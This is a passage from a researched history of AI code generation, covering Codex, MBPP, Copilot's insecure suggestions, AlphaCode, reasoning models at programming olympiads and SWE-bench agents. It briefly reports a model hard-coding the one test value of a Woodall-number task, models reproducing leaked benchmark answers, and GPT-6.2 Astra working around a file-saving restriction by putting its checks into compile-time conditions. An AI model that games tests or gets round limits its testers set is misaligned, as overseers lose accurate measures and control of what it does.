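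In another test, the prompt included code with subtle bugs before the function Codex had to write. Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The gap grew with model size. Larger models were better at continuing the text in the prompt, including buggy code.

### A general language model at Google

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) reported similar experiments at Google a month after OpenAI published its own. The models had between 244 million and 137 billion parameters and were trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. The training text included programming tutorials and question-and-answer sites, but no source files as such. Pages containing code made up less than 1 per cent of the tokens.

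For the Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) benchmark, paid contributors wrote 974 short Python tasks, each with a one-sentence description, a solution and three tests. Finding the maximum of two numbers was among the easiest. Each prompt contained a few solved tasks, followed by the new task's description and its three tests. The share of tasks solved rose steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, and the largest model solved 59.6 per cent of the test tasks in at least one of 80 attempts. Training on 374 further examples added about 10 percentage points for most model sizes.

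These scores are not directly comparable with Codex's, because the tasks are different and on MBPP the model was shown the tests used to grade its programs. It seems to have made little use of them, since it solved only three fewer problems when shown one test instead of three. Very occasionally, though, it did exploit them. One task was to recognise Woodall numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23, 63. The only positive example in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a program that returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else.

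A more common problem was that the tests were too weak. One task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. All of the model's successful programs removed every occurrence instead, and they passed because no test string contained the character more than twice. When Austin and colleagues wrote tougher tests for 50 tasks, the number solved fell from 33 to 29. By that estimate, about 12 per cent of the apparent solutions were wrong.

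Many failures came from tasks that resembled more common ones. When asked for the largest number it could form from a list of digits, the model returned the largest digit. An earlier model made the same kind of error on the "Brawl" card, writing a more familiar effect than the one described.

Austin and colleagues also asked the largest model to predict what a given program would output. It was right 16 per cent of the time when given only the code, and 27 per cent when given two examples of inputs and outputs instead. They concluded that the model could write programs without being able to work out what they do. On 50 programming tasks, however, up to four one-sentence hints from a person raised its success rate from 30 to over 65 per cent. Later coding agents get similar corrections from error messages and test results instead of from a person.

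### What made the difference

The evidence is clearest for the effect of the training data. The 12-billion-parameter versions of Codex and GPT-3 had the same design, but Codex solved 28.8 per cent of HumanEval and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, whose training data contained a smaller share of code than Codex's, did about as well as a Codex model one twentieth of its size. Google's results complicate this a little, since a model trained on text with hardly any code still solved most of MBPP when given 80 attempts at each task. However, that model was more than ten times larger than Codex, and the tasks were very basic.

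Increasing Codex's size a thousandfold, with the same training data, raised pass@1 from 2 to 28.8 per cent. The model's error in predicting unseen code also fell smoothly, by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in size. These results gave developers good reason to expect that larger models would be better still.

The transformer's contribution is harder to isolate because neither team trained an older kind of network on the same data. The best evidence comes from RobustFill, which became much more accurate with attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Without something similar, a model probably could not have used a docstring to write the last line of a function.

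Grading by execution measured Codex's progress but did not improve the model itself. BLEU was no substitute, as Austin and colleagues also found almost no relation between BLEU scores and the share of programs that worked. OpenAI also used execution to help train Codex-S. It collected about 50,000 problems with tests from contest sites and open-source projects, and discarded those that Codex failed in all 100 attempts, judging them probably ambiguous or too hard. Training on the rest raised pass@1 by 9 percentage points.

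### HumanEval and MBPP since 2021

Later models have surpassed all of these scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 47.0 per cent for a later OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, and 69.5 per cent for an open model of 34 billion parameters. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, describes both HumanEval and MBPP as saturated: nearly every current model solves nearly all the problems, so the benchmarks are no longer useful for comparing them.

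HumanEval's problems have also leaked into training data. According to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), earlier studies found that 8 to 18 per cent of the benchmark overlapped directly with training datasets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four recent models a HumanEval problem and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Some wrote out other problems from the benchmark word for word, with the official solutions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval this way, including the misspelling "examble". The other three models reproduced 73.8, 9.1 and 6.7 per cent.

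ERNIE scored 100 per cent on HumanEval under standard testing. Counting every leaked problem as wrong reduces the score to 3.66 per cent. This is a lower limit, since the model could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having memorised them. MBPP has leaked much less, and none of the four models reproduced more than 9.2 per cent of its problems.

Codex's own result is less doubtful because OpenAI collected the training data in May 2020, before it published the problems. However, similar exercises may well have been on GitHub already.

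### GitHub Copilot

GitHub released Copilot, an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. It ran on a production version of Codex. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that a small group of testers had access and that hundreds of GitHub developers were already using it daily. GitHub planned to sell it if the preview went well, and made it generally available in 2022.

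As the programmer types, Copilot sends part of the file to the model and suggests a continuation, which can be a single line or a whole function. The programmer can accept it, ignore it or open a list of alternatives. Similar tools already existed, but the best free model from Tabnine, one of the leading tools, solved only 2.6 per cent of HumanEval problems on its first attempt, about as many as the smallest versions of Codex.

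Copilot could suggest code for almost any task in any popular language, a far larger scope than Flash Fill's. But users had to check its suggestions by reading the code and thinking about inputs that might break it, rather than by looking down a column of results as they could with Flash Fill. OpenAI warned that people, especially beginners, might come to rely too heavily on suggestions that only looked correct.

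### Insecure suggestions

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested Copilot's code for security weaknesses, which ordinary tests rarely catch. They wrote 89 unfinished programs that a careless completion would make vulnerable, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, as were 39 per cent of the suggestions that Copilot ranked first, which hurried or inexperienced users are most likely to accept.

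The main set of scenarios covered 18 of the 25 types of weakness on a widely used list of the most dangerous ones. About 50 per cent of the C programs and 38 per cent of the Python programs were vulnerable. In C, Copilot's code often wrote text into a block of memory too small for it, or used memory without checking that the computer had provided it. In Python, it often protected passwords with MD5, a method that experts once considered safe and that still appears in a lot of old code.

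The surrounding code strongly affected how often the generated programs were vulnerable. One series of tests on database queries looked for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. None of 18 were vulnerable when the file already contained a similar function written safely, but 17 of 18 were when that function was written unsafely. This matches OpenAI's finding that Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to the comment did not help, as 10 of 25 programs were then vulnerable, though the increase from 6 could be due to chance.

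Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose situations where it is easy to make a mistake, so their figure of 40 per cent is not an estimate of how much of Copilot's everyday code was insecure. On the other hand, they checked each program for only one weakness, counted doubtful cases as safe and did not test whether the programs worked.

They also had no human programmers for comparison. Kadam's review cites two later studies that did involve people. In one, Copilot completed code in which human developers had once introduced a vulnerability. It reproduced the vulnerability more often than the fix, though not every time. In the other, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Kadam found that leading models in 2026 still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in a benchmark based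 on real repositories.

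## Many attempts, filtered by tests: AlphaCode and its successors

Codex solved far more problems with 100 attempts than with one, but someone still had to find the correct program among them. AlphaCode, presented in 2022 by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, automated that step for programming contests. It wrote up to a million programs for each problem, ran them and submitted at most ten. Later systems moved part of this search into the model's own reasoning. In August 2026, a system that combined the two approaches beat the best human score at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils.

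### Why running the programs helps

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A million attempts will then include about 100 correct programs, but ten programs picked at random have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of them. If a quick test removes 99 per cent of the programs but none of the correct ones, 10,000 remain, and ten random picks have nearly a 10 per cent chance of including a correct one. If another step groups programs that behave alike, the 100 correct ones end up together, and one pick from that group is enough.

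Filtering the programs does not make the model more reliable. The method works if the model writes a correct program at least occasionally and the tests reject wrong programs much more often than correct ones.

### What a contest problem looks like

A contest problem is a few paragraphs of English with one or two example tests. The contest site runs each submission on hidden tests and rejects programs that are wrong or too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem called "Backspace". Given two strings s and t, the program must decide whether someone could produce t by typing s and pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. Most HumanEval docstrings more or less describe the method, but here the programmer has to come up with one.

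AlphaCode's solution works backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, which also deleted the letter before it, so the program removes both letters from s. For s = abb and t = a, it removes both b's, matches the a and outputs yes.

The problem statement gives four examples:

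| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | Yes |
| ababa | bb | No |
| aaa | aaaa | No |
| aababa | ababa | Yes |

A program that only checks whether s ends with t gets all four right. It fails on abb and a.

### From a million programs to ten

DeepMind pretrained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of public code in 12 languages, then fine-tuned it on 13,328 contest problems with people's correct and incorrect submissions. Each submission carried a label showing which kind it was, so the model could learn from the wrong ones too. For a new problem, the prompt always contained the label for a correct solution. AlphaCode then worked in four steps:

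1. **Generate:** The model writes up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Each prompt includes a random difficulty rating and random topic tags, to make the programs more varied.
2. **Filter:** AlphaCode runs every program on the example tests and discards those that fail.
3. **Group:** A second model, trained to write test inputs, makes up new ones. AlphaCode runs the remaining programs on these and groups those that give the same outputs.
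4. **Submit:** AlphaCode submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a total of ten.

Filtering removed more than 99 per cent of the programs. It removed all of them for about one problem in ten, but left tens of thousands for others.

The third step is useful even though nobody knows the right outputs for the new inputs. For example, given abb and a as input, programs that only check how s ends would answer no and correct programs would answer yes, so they would fall into different groups. Submitting from the largest group first worked best. Li and colleagues suggest this is because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can be wrong in many ways. If enough programs make the same mistake, though, the largest group will be a wrong one.

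### How well AlphaCode did

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten contests held on the site Codeforces in December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average ranking was in the top 54.3 per cent, slightly below the middle. They estimated its rating at 1238, which put it in the top 28 per cent of users who had competed in the previous six months. This is better than its contest ranking, probably because stronger players enter more contests. AlphaCode mostly solved the easier problems.

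"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" measured how more samples affected the solve rate on 117 problems that had appeared after all the training data. The table shows the percentage solved with at most ten submissions per problem.

| Model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
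| 41 billion, with grouping | 21.0 | 26.2 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

Drawing ten times as many samples raised the share of problems solved by about four percentage points on average. At that rate, solving half the problems would take about 4 billion samples per problem, and the gains were already shrinking. Improving the model was more efficient than drawing more samples. The two models did equally well with 1,000 samples, but the larger one was 1.7 points ahead with a million.

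Generating more programs helped only because of how AlphaCode chose which ones to submit. When Li and colleagues picked the ten submissions at random without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat however many programs the model wrote. Even with filtering and grouping, AlphaCode solved far fewer problems than it would have with perfect selection, because it often failed to submit a correct program it had written.

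### Wrong programs that pass the tests

On Codeforces, the contest's own hidden tests decided whether a program was correct. For their own experiments, Li and colleagues had to use tests collected from the site, which cuts off the longest ones. They read one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a smaller version of AlphaCode seemed to have solved. When programs only had to pass the collected tests, 62 per cent of those accepted were wrong.

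They then made more tests by altering the existing inputs, and kept a new input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output. This raised the average from 12 tests per problem to 204. After they also dropped problems with too few tests, only 4 per cent of the accepted programs were wrong, though another 42 per cent gave the right answers but were too slow. In the same inspection, 60 per cent of accepted programs were wrong on APPS, and 30 per cent on HumanEval, the benchmark OpenAI had written for Codex.

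Generating more programs makes this problem worse, because each extra program is another chance for a wrong one to pass.

Adding tests is harder during a contest, when there are no correct solutions to compare with. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) calls this the missing-oracle problem, because a test needs the right output, which is what the program is supposed to find. When CodeSIM, an earlier system, asked a language model to write tests and their expected outputs, its score fell by 9.3 percentage points. CodeSIM therefore had the model trace the program's steps without running it, but models often judged faulty code to be correct.

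Lee and Huang's system, SolidCoder, runs the program and checks properties that any correct output must have. A sorted list, for instance, must be in order and contain the same elements as the original. Using GPT-4o, SolidCoder solved 77.0 per cent of the contest problems in AlphaCode's test set on the first submission, compared with 72.7 per cent for CodeSIM using the same model. These properties only partly specify the correct output, so a wrong program can still satisfy them all.

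### Reasoning models do more of the search themselves

AlphaCode wrote each program independently of the others. A reasoning model instead uses extra computation to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

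OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined whether such models still needed a selection procedure designed by people. It compared o3, o1's successor, with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further on programming and given a procedure much like AlphaCode's. The table shows their results in simulated Codeforces contests.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
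|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, without selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, filtering on the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Most of the benefit of selection came from the simple filter, which added 285 points to o1-ioi's rating. The rest of the procedure added 122.

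OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI under the same rules as the human contestants. They had ten hours for six problems and could make 50 submissions per problem. Each problem was worth 100 points, divided among several subtasks. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and grouped them by their outputs on 256 inputs it had also generated. A scoring formula that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads then ranked the groups.

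It scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. As with AlphaCode, the model had written much better programs than the selection procedure picked.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 within the limit of 50 submissions. The model generated 1,024 programs for each problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation.

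o3 also learned during training to check its own work. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs on small random inputs. Programmers who used Sketch had to write the slow version themselves. As with Sketch, the check can fail when the problem is misread, because both programs may contain the same misreading.

OpenAI concluded that o3's training had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary. But the study compared o3 without the procedure to a weaker model with it, so o3 might have scored even higher with better selection.

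### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, OpenAI's models reached the gold-medal level at the IOI. They also solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a five-hour contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

Models that anyone can download also reached the gold level on the 2025 IOI problems, with a lot of sampling. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points for a model with 30 billion parameters, just above the gold threshold of 438.3. That model also solved ten of the 12 ICPC problems, although two of them took more than 100 submissions.

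Przemysław Dębiak, who had once worked at OpenAI, won one major contest that year, the AtCoder World Tour Finals, with an OpenAI model in second place. Contestants had ten hours to find the best solution they could to an optimisation problem. *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'* (홍, 2026), a Korean newspaper profile, attributes the win to intuition built through years of practice.

By 2026, leading systems were again using selection procedures. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCorrect, a method from the chip company NVIDIA. In each round, a reasoning model writes up to 200 programs, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ as much as possible. The contest site returns a score for each subtask, and the next round's prompt includes those scores and three of the earlier programs. Five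 rounds use up the 50 allowed submissions.

Their larger model averaged 304 points on the 2025 IOI problems with one program per problem, 344 after one round of GenCorrect and 502 after five. In August 2026, a version adapted for the contest ran on the new IOI problems before they were released to the public. It was an unofficial entry with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. The human winner, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

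The gain from repeated rounds depended on how much the feedback revealed. At the ICPC, the feedback is only pass or fail. The larger model solved 9.0 of the 2025 ICPC problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving.

General-purpose models can now solve some of the hardest contest problems without a special system around them. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal NetEase, describes an informal test on a Codeforces problem from 21 November 2026. Only one of 519 contestants had solved it, after almost 110 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in 12.5 minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. However, the contestants had seven problems to work on, while the models had only this one.

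The testers compared both programs with a slow brute-force solution on 10,000 small cases and found no errors. They did not submit the programs to Codeforces. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, returned a command to write and run its own brute-force program to check a rule it had guessed. The testers had switched off its tools for that run, so it never produced a solution.

GPT-6.2 Astra worked around a similar restriction on an easier problem from the same contest. It could run commands but not save files, so it had nowhere to put a finished program. It wrote its checks as conditions for the compiler to verify while translating the code, so the program never had to run.

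### Evolutionary search: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In some tasks, the checker can score how good a program is as well as test whether it works. An evolutionary search uses that score to build on earlier attempts. It keeps a collection of programs, gives a few of the best to a language model and prompts it to write a better one. It then runs and scores the new program, and adds it to the collection if it is good enough.

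*Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a DeepMind system of this kind, and applied it to finding large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points on a grid with three positions in each direction, chosen so that no three lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. FunSearch evolved a short function that sets the order in which points are tried. In eight dimensions, this function produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

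AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper of the same name, can change much longer programs. One of its tasks was to improve a program that searches for ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method for two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The improved program found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

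Both results can be checked without trusting the language model. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can prove that the 512 points are a cap set by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. The multiplication method can be confirmed with algebra, by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of a matrix product. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work only when someone can write a scoring program, and nobody knows how to write one for most everyday software.

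### What counterexamples and proofs add

Sketch's counterexample-guided loop also paired a generator with a checker, but it used each failing input to guide the next candidate. AlphaCode had one or two examples for each problem and discarded the programs that failed them, without using the failures to improve later programs. GenCorrect recovers some information from failures, but a subtask score does not identify the failing input.

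If Sketch's generator cannot fill the holes, this proves that no values fit, whereas a solution may still exist after a million samples have failed.

AlphaCode differed from Sketch most in how a successful search ended. Sketch stopped when a solver had proved that no counterexample was left, at least among inputs of a fixed size. AlphaCode never proved a program correct and submitted candidates until one passed the hidden tests or it ran out of submissions. But it could start from a few paragraphs of English and write whole programs in C++ or Python, without an outline from a programmer.

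Brute-force checking can sometimes give a guarantee like Sketch's. The slow program in NetEase's test could handle games in which each player has one to four pieces, in five possible sizes. There are only 15,625 such positions, so a computer could check every one. Agreement on all of them would prove that the fast program matches the slow one for games of that size, but larger games would need a separate proof.

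## From single functions to whole repositories: SWE-bench and SWE-agent

A contest problem states the whole task and starts from an empty file, but most professional programming means changing existing code, often because a user has reported a bug. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago built a benchmark called SWE-bench from such reports, and the best language model they tested fixed about one in 50. By September 2026 the top score on a cleaned-up version was 97 per cent, but OpenAI had already stopped reporting its scores on that version because it no longer trusted the benchmark.

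### A bug report instead of a problem statement

Projects on GitHub keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and requests for new features. A programmer who wants to resolve an issue sends a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers can review and merge. The change is a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into tasks. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's complete code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch. The next table compares SWE-bench with HumanEval, the benchmark OpenAI wrote for Codex.

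| | HumanEval | SWE-bench (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A docstring | An issue of 195 words |
| Existing code | A function header | 438,000 lines in 3,010 files |
| Human solution | One function | 33 changed lines in three functions |
| Tests | 7.7 | 121 |

An issue usually describes a symptom, so the model has to find the cause somewhere in thousands of files. It also has to avoid breaking existing code, a risk that doesn't exist when it writes a program from scratch.

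### How pull requests became graded tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each one, they ran the new tests on the code before and after the fix. They dropped those where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

SWE-bench grades a patch by applying it and running two groups of tests. The first group contains tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, which check whether the patch resolves the issue. The second group, a median of 51 tests per task, contains tests that passed both before and after the fix, which check that existing features still work. A patch must pass every test in both groups. The model never sees the tests that came with the fix.

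The method needed little human labour because programmers had already written the issues, fixes and tests for their own purposes. But they wrote each test to check one particular fix, not to define what every correct fix must do, and this later caused a lot of trouble. The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 850 from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy, which together make up more than half of the benchmark.

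### Why the first models failed

No model in 2023 could read a whole codebase at once. Jimenez and colleagues therefore selected files with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue. They put the top-ranked files into the prompt and gave the model one attempt to write a patch. Anthropic's Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96 per cent of the tasks, or about 45.

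Finding the code to change was only part of the difficulty. BM25 retrieval, limited to 27,000 tokens, found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. But when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it still solved only 4.8 per cent of the tasks. Showing it only the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side raised this to 5.9 per cent.

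Claude 2 performed worse with more context. It solved 1.96 per cent of tasks when given 13,000 tokens of code and 1.22 per cent when given 50,000, even though the longer prompts contained more of the relevant files.

The models also had to write the patch file in one go, without running any code. A patch has to match the existing code closely, and only 43 per cent of Claude 2's patches could be applied. A human programmer would have searched the code, run it, looked at the result and tried again.

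### The agent loop

A coding agent works more like that programmer. Much of the same team built one called SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024). In each turn, the model writes a short note about what to do next, called a thought, and one command. SWE-agent runs the command and adds the output, called the observation, to the prompt for the next turn. The loop ends when the model submits its changes or the run has cost $4.

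The language model still only predicts text. The software around it, known as the scaffold, runs the commands, controls how much of their output goes into the prompt, and keeps a record of earlier turns.

With GPT-4 Turbo as its model, SWE-agent solved 12.47 per cent of SWE-bench. The same model had solved 1.31 per cent with BM25 retrieval and a single attempt, so the loop and its tools raised the number of solved tasks more than ninefold. SWE-agent also cost about 12 times as much per solved task ($1.59 instead of $0.13).

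### An interface for a language model

Yang and colleagues thought of language models as a new kind of computer user whose needs differ from people's. A person can ignore most of what is on a screen, but a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can distract it. Many Linux commands also print nothing when they succeed, so a model that edits a file with them gets no feedback on what it changed.

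SWE-agent therefore added its own commands to the Linux command line, or shell:

- **Search** lists the places where a name or phrase occurs. If there are more than 50, it lists none of them and suggests a more specific search.
- **The file viewer** shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
- **The editor** replaces a range of lines with new text and then shows the result. A linter, which is a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket, checks each edit. If the edit introduces a serious error, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model what went wrong.

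SWE-agent also shortens the record of earlier turns by reducing all but the last five observations to a single line each, so that the model doesn't rely on outdated views of a file.

To find out which parts mattered, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time and ran the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler tasks.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
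| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
| Every observation kept in full | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% |

The editor mattered most. Without it, the agent did no better than with the bare shell, because it had to rewrite whole files or use a search-and-replace tool that handles multi-line edits poorly.

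The worst search tool was modelled on search in text editors made for people, where the user steps from one match to the next. A person stops after a few matches, but the agent tended to go through all of them until it ran out of money or space in the prompt, and it would have done better with no search tool.

The smaller differences are less certain. The gap between 18.0 and 16.3 per cent is five tasks out of 300, and repeated runs of the same agent did not always solve the same ones. The interface helped Claude 3 Opus as well as GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46 per cent of the full benchmark with SWE-agent, compared with 3.79 per cent with BM25.

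### One repair from issue to patch

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints a small task from Django with its official fix. According to the issue, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. Two pieces of code check usernames, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets, and both use a pattern that ends in a dollar sign. In Python, the dollar sign matches at the end of the text or just before a final line break, so "alice" followed by a line break is accepted.

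An agent with SWE-agent's commands could fix this as follows:

1. It searches for "UsernameValidator" and finds both checks in a file called validators.py.
2. It writes a short script that tries "alice" plus a line break on each check, and runs it. Both accept the name, which confirms the bug.
3. It opens validators.py and replaces the dollar sign in the first pattern with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.
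4. It runs the script again. The first check now rejects the name, but the second still accepts it.
5. It makes the same change to the second pattern and runs the script once more. Both checks reject the name.
6. It runs Django's existing tests for usernames, deletes the script and submits.

The resulting patch changes two lines, as the human fix did. If the agent had forgotten the second pattern, it would have discovered the mistake in step 4. A model that made the same mistake while writing the patch in one attempt would have submitted an incomplete fix.

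Real runs tended to follow this order. Yang and colleagues found that in all 286 tasks SWE-agent solved with GPT-4 Turbo, the run began either by creating a file to reproduce the problem or by searching for the code responsible. From the fifth turn on, the two most common actions were editing a file and running Python.

### Compounding errors and recovery

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Dijkstra's formula for programs of many components applies here too, with steps in place of components: 100 steps at 99 per cent each all come out right only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An agent can improve on this by running the code. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, and that the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes. The chance that a step leaves a lasting mistake is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of finishing n steps without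 one is

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If a task takes 100 steps and an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of success is 37 per cent. Repairing half of its mistakes raises that to 61 per cent. Repairing nine out of ten raises it to 90 per cent, as much as making each step ten times less likely to go wrong.

The linter rejected at least one edit in 52 per cent of SWE-agent's runs with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. The model eventually succeeded in 90.5 per cent of the edits it set out to make, but after one rejection it recovered only 57.2 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and these clearly were not. A string of failed edits was the main cause of failure in 23.4 per cent of the unsolved tasks.

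Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost a median of $1.21, while unsuccessful runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Yang and colleagues concluded that a bigger budget would probably not have helped much.

Running code exposes a mistake only if the agent checks for the right thing. An agent that misunderstands the issue will write a test script with the same misunderstanding, and the script will pass. In 52 per cent of the unsolved tasks, the patch either didn't fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly, for instance only for the case described in the issue. GPT-4o sorted the failures into categories, and its labels matched the researchers' on 87 per cent of a sample.

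### Devin and Agentless

In March 2024, before SWE-agent was released, a start-up called Cognition attracted attention with Devin, an agent it described as an AI software engineer. Devin had its own shell, editor and web browser, and worked through a task by itself. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86 per cent of a random quarter of SWE-bench. The best published score at the time for a system that was not told which files to edit was 1.96 per cent.

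Devin convinced many people that a model in a loop could do real programming work, but it was a closed product, so nobody outside Cognition could tell which parts made it succeed. SWE-agent came out within weeks and did almost as well. It was open source, so other researchers could change its parts and measure the effect, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiments with the interface.

A few months later, *Agentless* (Xia, Deng et al., 2024) questioned whether the loop was needed. Its system follows a fixed sequence, so the model never decides what to do next. The model picks suspicious files from a list, then functions within those files, then the lines to change, and writes several patches for those lines. The system runs tests on the patches, discards those that fail and submits the most common of the rest, much as AlphaCode filtered and grouped its contest programs.

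Agentless solved 32 per cent of SWE-bench Lite at about 70 cents per task, compared with 18 per cent and $1.67 for SWE-agent. Agentless used a newer model, GPT-4o, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to SWE-agent. Still, the argument behind Agentless was sound for the models of 2024. Each choice left to an agent is another chance to go wrong, and an agent that recovers from a failed edit only 57 per cent of the time may be better off with fewer choices.

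That argument weakens as models get better at noticing and fixing their mistakes. A fixed sequence designed for small bug fixes also can't handle other kinds of work, such as setting up a server or writing a new program.

### Better models, simpler scaffolds

The scaffold mattered less as models improved. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, mostly uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a shell. With only a shell, GPT-4 Turbo had solved 11 per cent of SWE-bench Lite. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where each task took just under ten minutes and cost $1.29. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese laboratory, scored 96.4 per cent at 10 cents per task.

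More elaborate scaffolds gave no advantage in this ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 per cent with OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that shares its name with the 2021 model. SWE-agent's special commands apparently made up for weaknesses that later models did not have.

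These scores can't be compared directly with Claude 2's 1.96 per cent, because SWE-bench Verified contains only some of the original tasks. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and removed those with unclear issues or unfair tests. The 500 that remained are mostly small jobs. In Vals AI's breakdown, 194 of them take under 15 minutes and another 261 take under an hour.

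Progress is clearer on the longer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025, solved 73 per cent of the shortest tasks but only 14 per cent of the 42 that take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 98 per cent of the shortest and 90 per cent of those 42. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because so many of them now solve nearly all the tasks.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

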